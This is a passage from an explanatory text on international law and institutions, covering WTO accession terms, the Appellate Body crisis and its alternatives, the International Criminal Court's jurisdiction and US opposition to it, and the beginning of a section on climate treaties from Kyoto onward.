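The protocol also contained a special safeguard, which let members temporarily restrict Chinese imports that rose suddenly. Under the general WTO rules, a country using a safeguard must show that imports are causing serious injury, and it must normally restrict imports from every country. For twelve years after China joined, any member could restrict Chinese goods alone and had to prove only a lesser injury. Barack Obama used this clause in 2009 to put an extra duty on Chinese tyres, starting at 35 per cent. China challenged the duty at the WTO and lost.

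Russia applied in 1993 and joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012. Europe supported its application partly in exchange for Russia ratifying a climate treaty. Russia agreed to cap its tariffs at an average of 7.8 per cent, compared with an average tariff of about 10 per cent in 2011, and to halve its permitted farm subsidies by 2018. It did not have to accept a special safeguard like China's.

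| Subject | Founders, 1947–48 | China, 2001 | Russia, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from first talks or application | Under seven months for the main talks | 15 years | 19 years |
| Existing laws that broke the rules | Could stay, in most areas | Had to change | Had to change |
| Safeguard aimed at one country | None | For 12 years | None |
| Taxes on exports | No limit | Banned except on 84 products | Ceilings on more than 700 products |
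| Special reviews of compliance | None | Yearly for eight years, then a final one | None |

China later lost two important cases over the export tax rule. It had restricted exports of raw materials and then of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and it defended the restrictions as conservation measures. In 2012 and 2014 the WTO's appeal judges held that China could not use the GATT's environmental exceptions to justify breaking the rule, which it had accepted in its protocol. Most members had made no such promise and could tax their exports freely.

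China accepted these terms mainly because it needed secure access to foreign markets. The United States already gave Chinese goods its normal tariffs, but under a 1974 law the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could overturn the renewal. If Congress had done so, Chinese goods would have faced the much higher tariffs set in 1930. Rich countries also planned to abolish their quotas on clothing by 2005, but only for WTO members. Russia mostly sold oil, gas and metals, which faced low tariffs almost everywhere, so it lost less by waiting to join.

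China joined the WTO partly because it feared exclusion, but Zhu Rongji, its prime minister, also wanted foreign commitments that would help him overcome domestic opposition to reforming state companies. China would probably have obtained easier terms by joining earlier. Dozens of former colonies joined the GATT without negotiating any tariff cuts, because a rule allowed the former colonial power to sponsor them. A small state that joined in the 1960s could therefore have much lighter obligations than China accepted in 2001.

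### The security exception

Members can also avoid their obligations after joining. GATT Article XXI lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, the arms trade or military supplies, or if the member takes it during war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades governments mostly avoided testing the limits of this exception. Sweden cited security in 1975 to justify quotas on imported shoes, arguing that it needed a shoe industry in case of war. It dropped most of the quotas within two years after other governments objected.

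A WTO panel first interpreted the article in April 2019, in a case Ukraine brought after Russia blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States, a third party, also argued that each state judges its own security needs. The panel disagreed and held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, the threat of it, a heightened crisis or general instability around a state. The member must also identify its security interests in good faith, and the measure must have some plausible connection to them. Russia won the case because its conflict with Ukraine meant that it met all these conditions.

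The United States fared worse. In 2018 Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports threatened industries that the armed forces depend on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs at the WTO. In December 2022 the panels ruled for all four, finding that a worldwide surplus of steel was not grave enough to count as an emergency in international relations. Joe Biden's administration appealed in January 2023. It kept the tariffs in some form and said it would not let WTO panels decide matters of American security.

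China had meanwhile retaliated with duties on American goods without waiting for a ruling. In August 2023 another panel held that this retaliation broke the rules too, and China appealed. The WTO could not hear either appeal because it no longer had any appeal judges.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

Under the GATT, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. The WTO's founders removed this veto. Members adopt a panel's ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser fails to comply, the winner can obtain permission to raise tariffs against it. To guard against mistaken rulings, the founders created the Appellate Body, a group of seven judges with four-year terms, three of whom hear each appeal.

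WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear an appeal. But Article 16 of the WTO's dispute rules prevents members from adopting a ruling while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". This gives every member much the same veto that the WTO's founders had removed. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals.

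American complaints about the judges predate Trump. Officials of both parties have said the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated their own rulings as binding precedent and restricted the use of anti-dumping duties in ways the members had never agreed to. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again and recalled that it had identified 56 examples of judges exceeding their powers between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some other governments share parts of this criticism, but most would rather reform the Appellate Body while it is working.

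The panels still function, and some losing governments choose to comply. Members brought 55 new cases between the end of 2019 and October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In the same article, WTO head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a "myth" that the system has stopped working.

In April 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada, Australia and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It is based on Article 25 of the dispute rules, which lets two members settle a case by arbitration if both agree. Participants promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals in any case between them. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal, and their award is binding. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn,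 2023) describes the procedure after its first award, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips.

Japan joined the MPIA, the WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement, in 2023, and Britain joined in 2025. The British government saw "no immediate prospect" of a solution to the main dispute, according to its trade strategy, quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). In October 2025, the arrangement had 58 members with 59.5 per cent of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova have joined since. The United States, Russia and India are not among the participants listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

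China's participation in the arrangement contrasts with its rejection of the South China Sea ruling. In July 2025 the arrangement's arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped owners of telecoms patents from suing abroad. China had agreed beforehand to accept the result, and as the world's largest exporter of goods it benefits when other countries have to accept rulings against them. But the arrangement doesn't cover disputes with the United States, which has not joined. In those disputes the losing side can still block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

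### Free-riding and the 90 per cent rule

Most-favoured-nation treatment, the WTO's central rule, requires a member to give every other member the best tariff it gives to any of them. Suppose the United States cuts its tariff on cameras in exchange for a Japanese cut on machine tools. South Korea can then export cameras at the lower American rate without cutting anything itself. If every country waits for others to make such bargains, there will be few of them. But the rule also protects Japan, whose bargain could otherwise lose its value the next day if the United States offered Korea an even lower tariff.

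The GATT's negotiators limited free-riding by bargaining over each product with its largest suppliers, who had the most to gain and so the most reason to offer concessions in return. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 applied a similar idea to a whole industry. Its participants agreed to abolish their tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecoms equipment and related goods for all WTO members. But the cuts would start only if countries with about 90 per cent of world trade in these products had joined by 1 April 1997. The first 29 participants, counting each EU state separately, had about 83 per cent. By the deadline others had joined and raised the share above 92 per cent, and the cuts began that July.

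Trade officials call this a critical-mass agreement. The threshold reduced the temptation to wait, because a large exporter that stayed out might have prevented the agreement from starting. It also limited free-riders to less than a tenth of the trade, which the participants could tolerate. India stayed out when more than 50 members extended the agreement to 201 more products in 2015, and its exporters still benefit from the others' tariff cuts.

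The method suited computers unusually well because many countries wanted cheap imported components for their own factories, so they gained from abolishing their tariffs whatever others did. A similar negotiation on environmental goods, such as solar panels and wind turbines, collapsed in December 2016, partly because China and the EU disagreed over whether to include bicycles. A threshold of 90 per cent can give a large exporter a veto.

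Parties to the WTO's agreement on government purchasing open many public contracts to one another's companies but have no obligations under it to other WTO members. China applied to join in 2007 and is still negotiating.

American officials now want to weaken most-favoured-nation treatment. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told reporters in October 2026 that the rule "can actually create free riders", according to IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026). He objected that it would make the United States treat Britain and China alike. His office had noted in a March 2026 report to other WTO members that the EU had also raised doubts about the rule, according to Nandi's *Ahead of WTO's 14th ministerial meet, USTR pushes rethink in MFN norm*. Free-riding does occur, but a critical-mass agreement can limit it without setting a different tariff for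 each country.

### American tariffs and dues in late 2026

The United States has already stopped following the rule in much of its tariff policy. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. His administration replaced them with a 10 per cent charge on imports and justified it to the WTO under GATT Article XII, which allows import restrictions to protect a country's financial reserves. Other members questioned whether US reserves needed protecting, according to EIN Presswire's *WTO members review temporary US import surcharges* (2026). The charge ended on 24 July. That month the administration put duties of 10 or 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 trading partners, which it accused of failing to block imports made with forced labour.

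On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a further set of tariffs on 14 economies, including China, the EU, India and Japan, for producing more than their markets need. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) lists proposed rates from 15 per cent for the EU to 35 per cent for Vietnam, whose rate would be 20 per cent if it signed a trade deal. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), and none of these tariffs is yet in force.

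Brazil has challenged two American duties, of 25 and 12.5 per cent, and asked for a panel on 24 November. The United States objected, which a defendant may do once. If Brazil asks again, the WTO will set up the panel unless every member opposes it. But if the United States appealed a ruling for Brazil, neither country's tariffs would change and Brazil could not obtain permission to retaliate.

Any member can leave the WTO on six months' notice. The United States has stayed but has often paid its dues late. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States owed 23.09 million Swiss francs at the end of 2025, about 11 per cent of the WTO's annual budget, and that the WTO planned to cut spending by about a tenth. The penalties for being a year behind are mild. For example, American and Russian representatives could not chair WTO bodies.

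### China's 2025 statement and the Yaoundé conference

WTO agreements often give developing countries longer deadlines and lighter obligations. This is known as special and differential treatment. No agreement defines a developing country, so members classify themselves, as Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment*. American officials had long complained that China, the world's second-largest economy, claimed this status. In September 2025 Li Qiang, the Chinese prime minister, said China would not seek new special treatment in current or future negotiations.

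China's concession was limited. According to Kanth (2025), in *Trade*, China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the special treatment in its accession protocol. China also gave up little in practice, because WTO members have agreed on few new rules since it joined. The concession removed one American objection to WTO reform, but reform has not followed.

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but failed to agree on a plan for reform. They also failed to renew a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and films. Members had repeatedly extended the ban since 1998, but it then lapsed. The United States wanted a permanent ban and then offered compromises, but Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030, according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Many developing countries worry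 about losing customs revenue as trade moves online. Greer said that the WTO would "play only a limited role" in future trade policy, while Third World Network (2026), which campaigns for developing countries, blamed American strategy for the failure.

Smaller groups made more progress. The research institute IISD reported that 66 members arranged to apply an agreement on electronic commerce among themselves, while still hoping to make it part of the WTO's rules. The agreement permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, and at Yaoundé India alone blocked a separate agreement on investment under that requirement. The United States had declined to support the electronic commerce text in 2024, partly because it wanted a broader security exception. After Yaoundé, it invited other governments to join a separate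 ban on these duties outside the WTO.

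## The International Criminal Court without the United States, Russia and China

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, was adopted in July 1998 and entered into force in July 2002, after 60 states had ratified it. The Statute has 125 parties, including Britain and every member of the European Union, but not the United States, Russia, China or India. Staying out protects a major power less than it does under the law of the sea, because the Court can issue an arrest warrant for an American soldier or a Russian president, while the International Seabed Authority has no power over an American company that mines without its permission. Although it never joined, the United States has sought exemptions from the Statute for more than twenty years.

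### How the Court gets jurisdiction

Under Article 12 of the Statute, the Court has jurisdiction over crimes committed on a party's territory, whatever the nationality of the accused, and over crimes committed by a party's nationals anywhere. A non-party can accept the Court's jurisdiction over events on its territory by a declaration, as Ukraine did in 2014 and 2015. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the Court, even if the crimes were not committed on a party's territory or by a party's nationals. It has done so twice, for the Darfur region of Sudan in 2005 and for Libya in 2011.

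A party can ask the prosecutor to investigate, or the prosecutor can start an investigation with the judges' permission. But the Court must leave a case alone if a state with jurisdiction, whether or not it is a party, is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. Lawyers call this rule complementarity.

Suppose a soldier from a country that has not joined the Court shoots prisoners in a country that has. The Court has jurisdiction because the killings took place on a party's territory. If the soldier's own government puts him on trial in good faith, the Court cannot take the case. If his government ignores the killings, the judges can issue a warrant, and every party must arrest him if he enters its territory. If he had shot the prisoners in Syria, which is not a party, only the Security Council could have referred the case to the Court, and Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in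 2014.

### The American objection and the reply to it

American governments of both parties have argued that a treaty cannot bind a state that did not consent to it, and that the Court binds such a state when it tries the state's soldiers. They add that a soldier abroad usually acts on orders, so a trial would judge American policy as well as the soldier. The United States stations troops in more countries than any other state and has more people exposed to such charges.

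The negotiators in Rome knew about this objection. Kaul's *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction* traces Article 12 through German, South Korean and American proposals and a package from the Security Council's five permanent members. Germany wanted the Court to have jurisdiction over these crimes wherever they occurred. South Korea wanted any one of four links to be enough: the place of the crime, the nationality of the accused, the nationality of the victim, or the country holding the suspect. The final text kept only the first two. On the last day the United States tried to require non-parties' consent for jurisdiction over their nationals, and the conference voted 113 to 17, with 25 abstentions, not to consider the proposal.

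Defenders of the Court reply that states ordinarily have jurisdiction over crimes on their own territory. France can try an American for a murder in Paris without US consent, so it can also let a court it has joined try him. The Statute imposes no duties on the United States as a state. American courts have also tried foreigners under treaties that the defendant's country had not joined. In 1989 a jury in Washington convicted Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese hijacker, partly for hostage-taking, a crime Congress had created to carry out a convention that Lebanon had not yet joined.

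The comparison with a French trial is not exact. The United States can bargain with the French government over a prisoner, but not in the same way with an independent prosecutor. Many countries that host American troops have also signed agreements leaving the prosecution of those troops to the United States, and they arguably cannot pass on to the Court a power they have given up. Afghanistan, which joined the Court in 2003, had such an agreement. In March 2020 the Court's appeal judges authorised an investigation there, covering alleged torture by American forces and the CIA, among other crimes. They left the effect of these agreements for later, and the judges have not had to decide it since.

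The territorial argument is still the stronger one for ordinary soldiers, but it is less secure for presidents and prime ministers, who are normally immune from foreign courts while in office. Article 27 removes that immunity before the Court, but non-parties have never accepted it, and Article 98 bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would make a state violate another state's immunities. In 2019 the Court's appeal judges ruled that customary law gives heads of state no immunity before an international court, but many international lawyers disagree.

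### Votes and signatures

The conference adopted the Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. It did not record how each state voted, so the positions in the table are based on what governments said afterwards.

| State | Vote in July 1998 | Signature | Ratification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | December 2000, repudiated in May 2002 | None |
| Russia | For | September 2000, repudiated in November 2016 | None |
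| China | Against | Never | None |
| India | Abstained | Never | None |
| France | For | July 1998 | 2000 |
| Britain | For | November 1998 | 2001 |

Bill Clinton signed the Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature. He wanted the United States to keep some influence over the Court's rules, but said he would not recommend that his successor send the treaty to the Senate until the Court had met American concerns. George W. Bush's administration told the UN in May 2002 that the United States did not intend to become a party, which ended the country's limited duties as a signatory.

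Russia made a similar announcement on 16 November 2016, two days after the Court's prosecutor described the situation in Crimea as an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Both governments repudiated their signatures when prosecution of their own nationals had become more plausible.

China objected that the Court could try a non-party's nationals without that state's consent, that the Statute's definition of war crimes covered internal conflicts, and that the prosecutor could start cases without a referral. India also objected to the coverage of internal conflicts, as well as to the lack of a ban on using nuclear weapons and to the power of the Security Council, on which India has no permanent seat, to refer cases to the Court. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Court, but as permanent members of the Council they can vote on whether to refer other non-parties to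 it and can veto any referral of themselves.

### An opt-out for members and exemptions for outsiders

Article 120 forbids reservations, but Article 124 lets a new party refuse, for seven years, the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. France pressed for this opt-out because it had many troops on foreign missions. It used the opt-out when it ratified in 2000 and gave it up in 2008, a year before it would have expired. Colombia also used it. The parties voted in 2015 to delete Article 124, but too few have ratified the deletion for it to take effect. Ukraine, which became a party in January 2025, invoked the article only for war crimes by its own nationals.

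American officials complained that this let a party shield its soldiers from war crimes charges for seven years but gave non-parties no such option. To get a similar exemption, the United States used its Security Council veto on 30 June 2002, the day before the Statute entered into force, to block an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia, and it threatened to do the same to other peacekeeping missions.

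Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422. The resolution relied on Article 16 of the Statute, which lets the Council ask the Court to suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months. The Council asked the Court not to investigate personnel from non-parties for anything they did in missions the UN had set up or authorised. Critics, including Canada, argued that the negotiators had meant Article 16 for particular cases, not for exempting a whole class of people in advance.

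The Council renewed the request in Resolution 1487 in June 2003, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. By June 2004 newspapers had published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, spoke against another renewal. The United States could not get enough votes and withdrew its draft. The exemption had lasted two years without stopping any case.

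Later exemptions had no end date. When the Council referred Darfur to the Court in March 2005, Resolution 1593 gave states outside the Court, other than Sudan, exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel in operations there that the Council or the African Union had authorised. The United States abstained, which let the resolution pass. China, Algeria and Brazil also abstained, and Brazil objected to the exemption. Resolution 1970 on Libya, in February 2011, contained a similar clause, and all fifteen members voted for it, including the United States, Russia, China and India. When NATO began bombing Libya the next month, the clause covered American pilots but not the British and French pilots flying with them, because Britain and France belong to the Court. The Court's Statute has no such exemption, and no case has tested whether the judges would apply the ones in the resolutions.

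Non-parties got their most favorable terms on aggression, the crime of planning or launching an illegal war. The Statute listed this crime in 1998 but did not define it. The parties agreed on a definition in Kampala, Uganda, in 2010, with the United States attending as an observer. Under Article 15 *bis*, the Court cannot try a non-party's nationals for aggression, even if they attack a party, unless the Security Council refers the case. The parties thus dropped the territorial rule for aggression but kept it for the other three crimes. A party can also opt out. When the parties activated the new jurisdiction, which took effect in July 2018, Britain and France helped secure a decision that it would not cover nationals of parties that had not ratified the Kampala amendments.

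As a result, the Court can charge Vladimir Putin with war crimes in Ukraine but not with starting the war. Russia would veto a Security Council referral. Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, agreed in June 2025 to set up a separate tribunal for aggression.

### Agreements not to surrender Americans

From 2002 the United States also asked individual governments to promise never to hand Americans over to the Court. It based these non-surrender agreements on Article 98 of the Statute, which bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would breach certain agreements between states. The Statute's negotiators were mainly thinking of agreements on stationing troops abroad. The US agreements usually covered all American citizens, including tourists and contractors, and the EU told its members that signing such broad agreements would violate the Statute.

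In August 2002 Congress passed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, which cut off military aid to members of the Court that did not sign agreements not to surrender Americans to it. The Act exempted NATO members and some other allies, and let the president waive the cuts. It also authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans held by the Court. By the end of 2006 about a hundred governments had signed agreements, including more than forty members of the Court. More than fifty other governments had publicly refused.

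Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, compared states that signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the Court with states that refused, and examined the reasons governments gave. American power and the threat to military aid explained some of the signatures. But many of the governments that refused cited the Court's moral value or the importance of keeping their word. Kelley tested whether these statements reflected real motives, and found that states that had joined the Court and had a strong rule of law at home were less likely to sign. However, many of these states were also rich or belonged to NATO, so the United States had less to threaten them with. Statistical controls can only partly separate respect for commitments from freedom from pressure.

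The aid cuts ended up hurting the United States. American commanders complained that Latin American officers were going to China for training instead, and Congress repealed the restrictions on military aid between 2006 and 2008.

### Which states joined

Senegal was the first state to ratify the Court's founding treaty, in February 1999, and within eight years more than half the world's states had followed. In *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, Simmons and Danner (2010) asked why a government would let outsiders prosecute its own people. They modelled how soon each state ratified, and compared states by their experience of civil war and by how well their domestic institutions held leaders to account.

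Peaceful states joined the Court readily, since they risked little. More surprisingly, states with recent civil wars and weak institutions also joined readily. Simmons and Danner argue that a government nobody trusts can make a promise of restraint more believable by exposing itself to prosecution. States with civil wars and stronger institutions were slower to join, because they had other ways to make such promises. Simmons and Danner also found that, among the governments least able to make credible promises, ratification was associated with tentative steps towards less violence.

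Other researchers doubt the self-binding explanation. Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin found in 2013 that undemocratic states with weak courts and a violent past tended to stay out. In *Autocratic Consent to International Law* (2019), Hashimoto argued that autocrats who accepted the Court between 1998 and 2017 expected to be able to obstruct their own prosecution, which would let them use the Court as a threat against rivals. Uganda's government, for example, referred the war against the Lord's Resistance Army to the Court in 2003, and the judges issued warrants only for rebels.

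None of these explanations was designed for major powers. Self-binding would explain Russia's behaviour poorly. Russia was fighting in Chechnya and had weak courts when it signed the Statute in September 2000, but it still did not ratify. A state with a large army and a permanent veto on the UN Security Council has less need to reassure others than a government trying to end a civil war.

### Warrants that parties did not carry out

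The Court has no police and depends on its parties to make arrests. On 17 March 2023 it issued a warrant for Putin over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. In November 2024 it issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza. Russia and Israel are not parties, so the Court's jurisdiction in both cases depends on where the alleged crimes took place. Ukraine had accepted the Court's jurisdiction by declaration, and Palestine joined in 2015. Israel and the United States dispute that Palestine is a state able to join.

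American policy towards these two cases has been inconsistent. Neither Russia nor Israel had consented to the Court's jurisdiction, but Joe Biden called the warrant for Putin justified and the warrants for the Israelis outrageous. In 2023 he also ordered officials to share evidence with the Court for the case against Russia.

Several parties have failed to arrest people wanted by the court. Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president, visited South Africa in 2015 and Jordan in 2017, despite two warrants for his arrest. Mongolia received Putin in September 2024 and cited its dependence on Russian fuel. Hungary received Netanyahu in April 2025, and Tajikistan received Putin that October. The judges found that these governments had breached their duties, but the Statute provides no penalty beyond a report to the other parties or the Security Council. Within a week of the warrant for Netanyahu, France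 said that he had immunity because Israel was not a party.

The warrants still restrict travel. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in 2023 because South Africa would have had to arrest him.

### American sanctions

Donald Trump first imposed sanctions on Court officials in 2020, over the Afghanistan investigation, and Joe Biden lifted them in 2021. That year a new prosecutor said he would give the allegations against Americans lower priority. Press reports disagree on whether that part of the investigation is closed.

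Trump signed a new sanctions order in February 2025. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the Court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and one other lawyer, according to the Associated Press article *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). These people cannot enter the United States or use services connected to its financial system, and Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards.

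On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court itself. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, promising to cut off the Court's resources. The measures have not yet taken full effect, because American licences allow salaries, rent, member states' contributions and some other payments until 7 April 2027 (Libnanews, *CPI*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes this six-month period as an ultimatum to member states.

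Sanctions also reach companies outside the United States, because a bank that ignores them could lose access to the American financial system. The Court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid part of its 2026 salaries early, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). Diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the Court's money. IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Vowed to Dismantle the ICC 'Brick by Brick'* reports that an American court has blocked part of the sanctions for people who exchange speech-based services with the Court.

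On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin declared at a summit in Shenzhen that state consent and officials' immunities were paramount. JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit* quotes their statement that the Court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. Putin said afterwards that the declaration was not binding, but in it the leaders of the three main non-parties made the same objection to the Court.

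### Withdrawals and attempts to change the Statute

A party can leave on one year's notice. Until 2025 only Burundi and the Philippines had done so. South Africa and Gambia gave notice in 2016 and then cancelled it. Leaving does not end the Court's jurisdiction over earlier crimes. The Philippines left in 2019, but its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, went on trial on 30 November 2026 over killings committed while the country was still a party.

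Seven states are leaving the Court. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in 2025 that they would leave, calling it a tool of "neocolonial repression". Their withdrawals take effect in June 2027, according to Africanews' *Rights group urges African nation members to stand by the ICC* (2026). Chad, Venezuela, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan followed after the United States began urging parties to leave in July 2026.

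American pressure mattered in Chad. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that an American official asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership and that Chad acted four days later. Tajikistan had its own reason to leave, because the Court had criticised it in March for not arresting Putin. *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November and that its exit takes effect a year later.

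Hungary reversed its decision to leave the court. Viktor Orbán's government gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, but he lost the election in April 2026. Parliament then voted to stay by 133 to 37, with five abstentions (Newsit, *Η Ουγγαρία παραμένει μέλος του Διεθνούς Ποινικού Δικαστηρίου*, 2026). The withdrawal would have taken effect on 2 June (The Brussels Times, *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*).

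The United States wants to limit the Court's jurisdiction to nationals of its member countries, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. It also wants the Court to cancel the arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, according to World Israel News' *Guatemala pushing US, Israeli-backed plan to restrict ICC* (2026). At the members' annual meeting, which opened in The Hague on 30 November, Kenya proposed higher thresholds for investigating nationals of non-members and talks on the immunity of serving leaders. The Standard's *Kenya faces backlash over proposals to limit ICC powers* quotes Amnesty International's head calling the Kenyan speech "absolutely SHAMEFUL". Diplomats told Reuters that members were unlikely to accept blanket immunity for nationals of non-members.

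Even if they did, they could not change Article 12 before the American licences expire in April. If the parties could not reach consensus on an amendment, two thirds of them would have to vote to adopt it. Whether adopted by consensus or by vote, it would then need ratification by seven eighths of the parties (110 of the present 125). Infokava cites an estimate that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest. The parties could act sooner on immunity by seeking an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, but the opinion might not favour the United States.

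## Climate treaties from Kyoto to the second American exit from Paris

Nearly every state is a party to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Two further treaties grew out of it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for rich countries, while under the Paris Agreement of 2015 every party sets its own target. The United States signed Kyoto without ratifying it, has joined and left Paris twice, and is due to leave the Framework Convention in February 2027. Free-riding is easier on climate than in trade, because if Europe burns less coal, warming slows for everyone, including states that have promised nothing.

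### Two lists of countries

The Framework Convention entered into force in 1994. Its Annex I lists the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, along with Russia and other countries of the former Soviet bloc. All other parties count as developing countries. Article 3 refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities" and says developed countries should take the lead.

The Annex I countries accepted a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and most did too little to meet it. In Berlin in April 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate firmer limits for the years after 2000, with no new commitments for developing countries. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, led to the Kyoto Protocol.

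The lists have hardly changed since. The other parties cannot move a country into Annex I without its consent, so South Korea, Singapore and Qatar still count as developing countries, although all three are now richer per person than several Annex I members.

### The Senate's 95–0 vote

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution advised against signing any climate agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not bind the president, but it meant that the Senate would probably reject a treaty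 without commitments for developing countries.

The debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), was mainly about China. Hagel predicted that China would be the largest emitter by 2015 and argued that a treaty without it could not reduce world emissions. He cited a draft study for the Department of Energy on six heavy industries, including steel, cement and chemicals. The study concluded that limits on rich countries alone would mainly shift production and emissions to countries outside the treaty. Byrd added that it made more sense for China to build clean power stations than to refit dirty ones later. He did not want every country to have the same target, and thought a poorer country could start with a modest one.

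The vote was unanimous, even though the senators disagreed a good deal about climate policy, because the resolution described only a treaty they would all reject. Hagel doubted that global warming was a problem and opposed international trading in emission permits. Byrd thought that people were probably changing the climate and wanted a treaty. John Kerry, who voted for the resolution, favoured permit trading and complained that some of the resolution's sponsors wanted no treaty.

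China, India and their supporters defended the exemption mainly by arguing that rich countries had put most of the extra carbon dioxide into the air and that poor countries still emitted far less per person. Most of the earlier figures below come from World Bank data for 2003, cited in Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*. The later figures are rounded from the Global Carbon Project's estimates for 2024.

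| Country | Share of world CO2, 2003 | Share of world CO2, 2024 | Tonnes per person, 2003 | Tonnes per person, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 22% | 13% | 19.9 | 14 |
| China | 16% | 32% | 3.2 | 9 |
| India | 5% | 8% | about 1 | 2 |
| Russia | 6% | 5% | 10.3 | 12 |

The case for exempting India was strong and largely still is, but the case for exempting China weakened quickly. China passed the United States in annual emissions in about 2006, nine years earlier than Hagel had predicted, and now emits more per person than the European Union. However, the United States has emitted about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the industrial revolution, more than any other country. A rule that gave a country a target once it reached a certain income would have answered much of both complaints, but Kyoto had no such rule.

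### How Russia came to hold a veto

The parties adopted the Protocol on 11 December 1997. Annex I countries were to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average over 2008 to 2012. The American target was a 7 per cent cut, the European Union's 8 per cent and Japan's 6 per cent, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would cost too much and treated developing countries too leniently, as Physics Today's *Russia to Ratify Climate Protocol* (2004) reports.

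Under Article 25, the Protocol needed ratification by 55 parties to the Framework Convention. These had to include Annex I countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. A state would have needed more than 45 per cent of those emissions to block the Protocol alone, and none had that much. The United States had the largest share, 36.1 per cent. Its departure changed the position of everyone else:

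- With every Annex I country except the United States, the total was 100 − 36.1 = 63.9 per cent.
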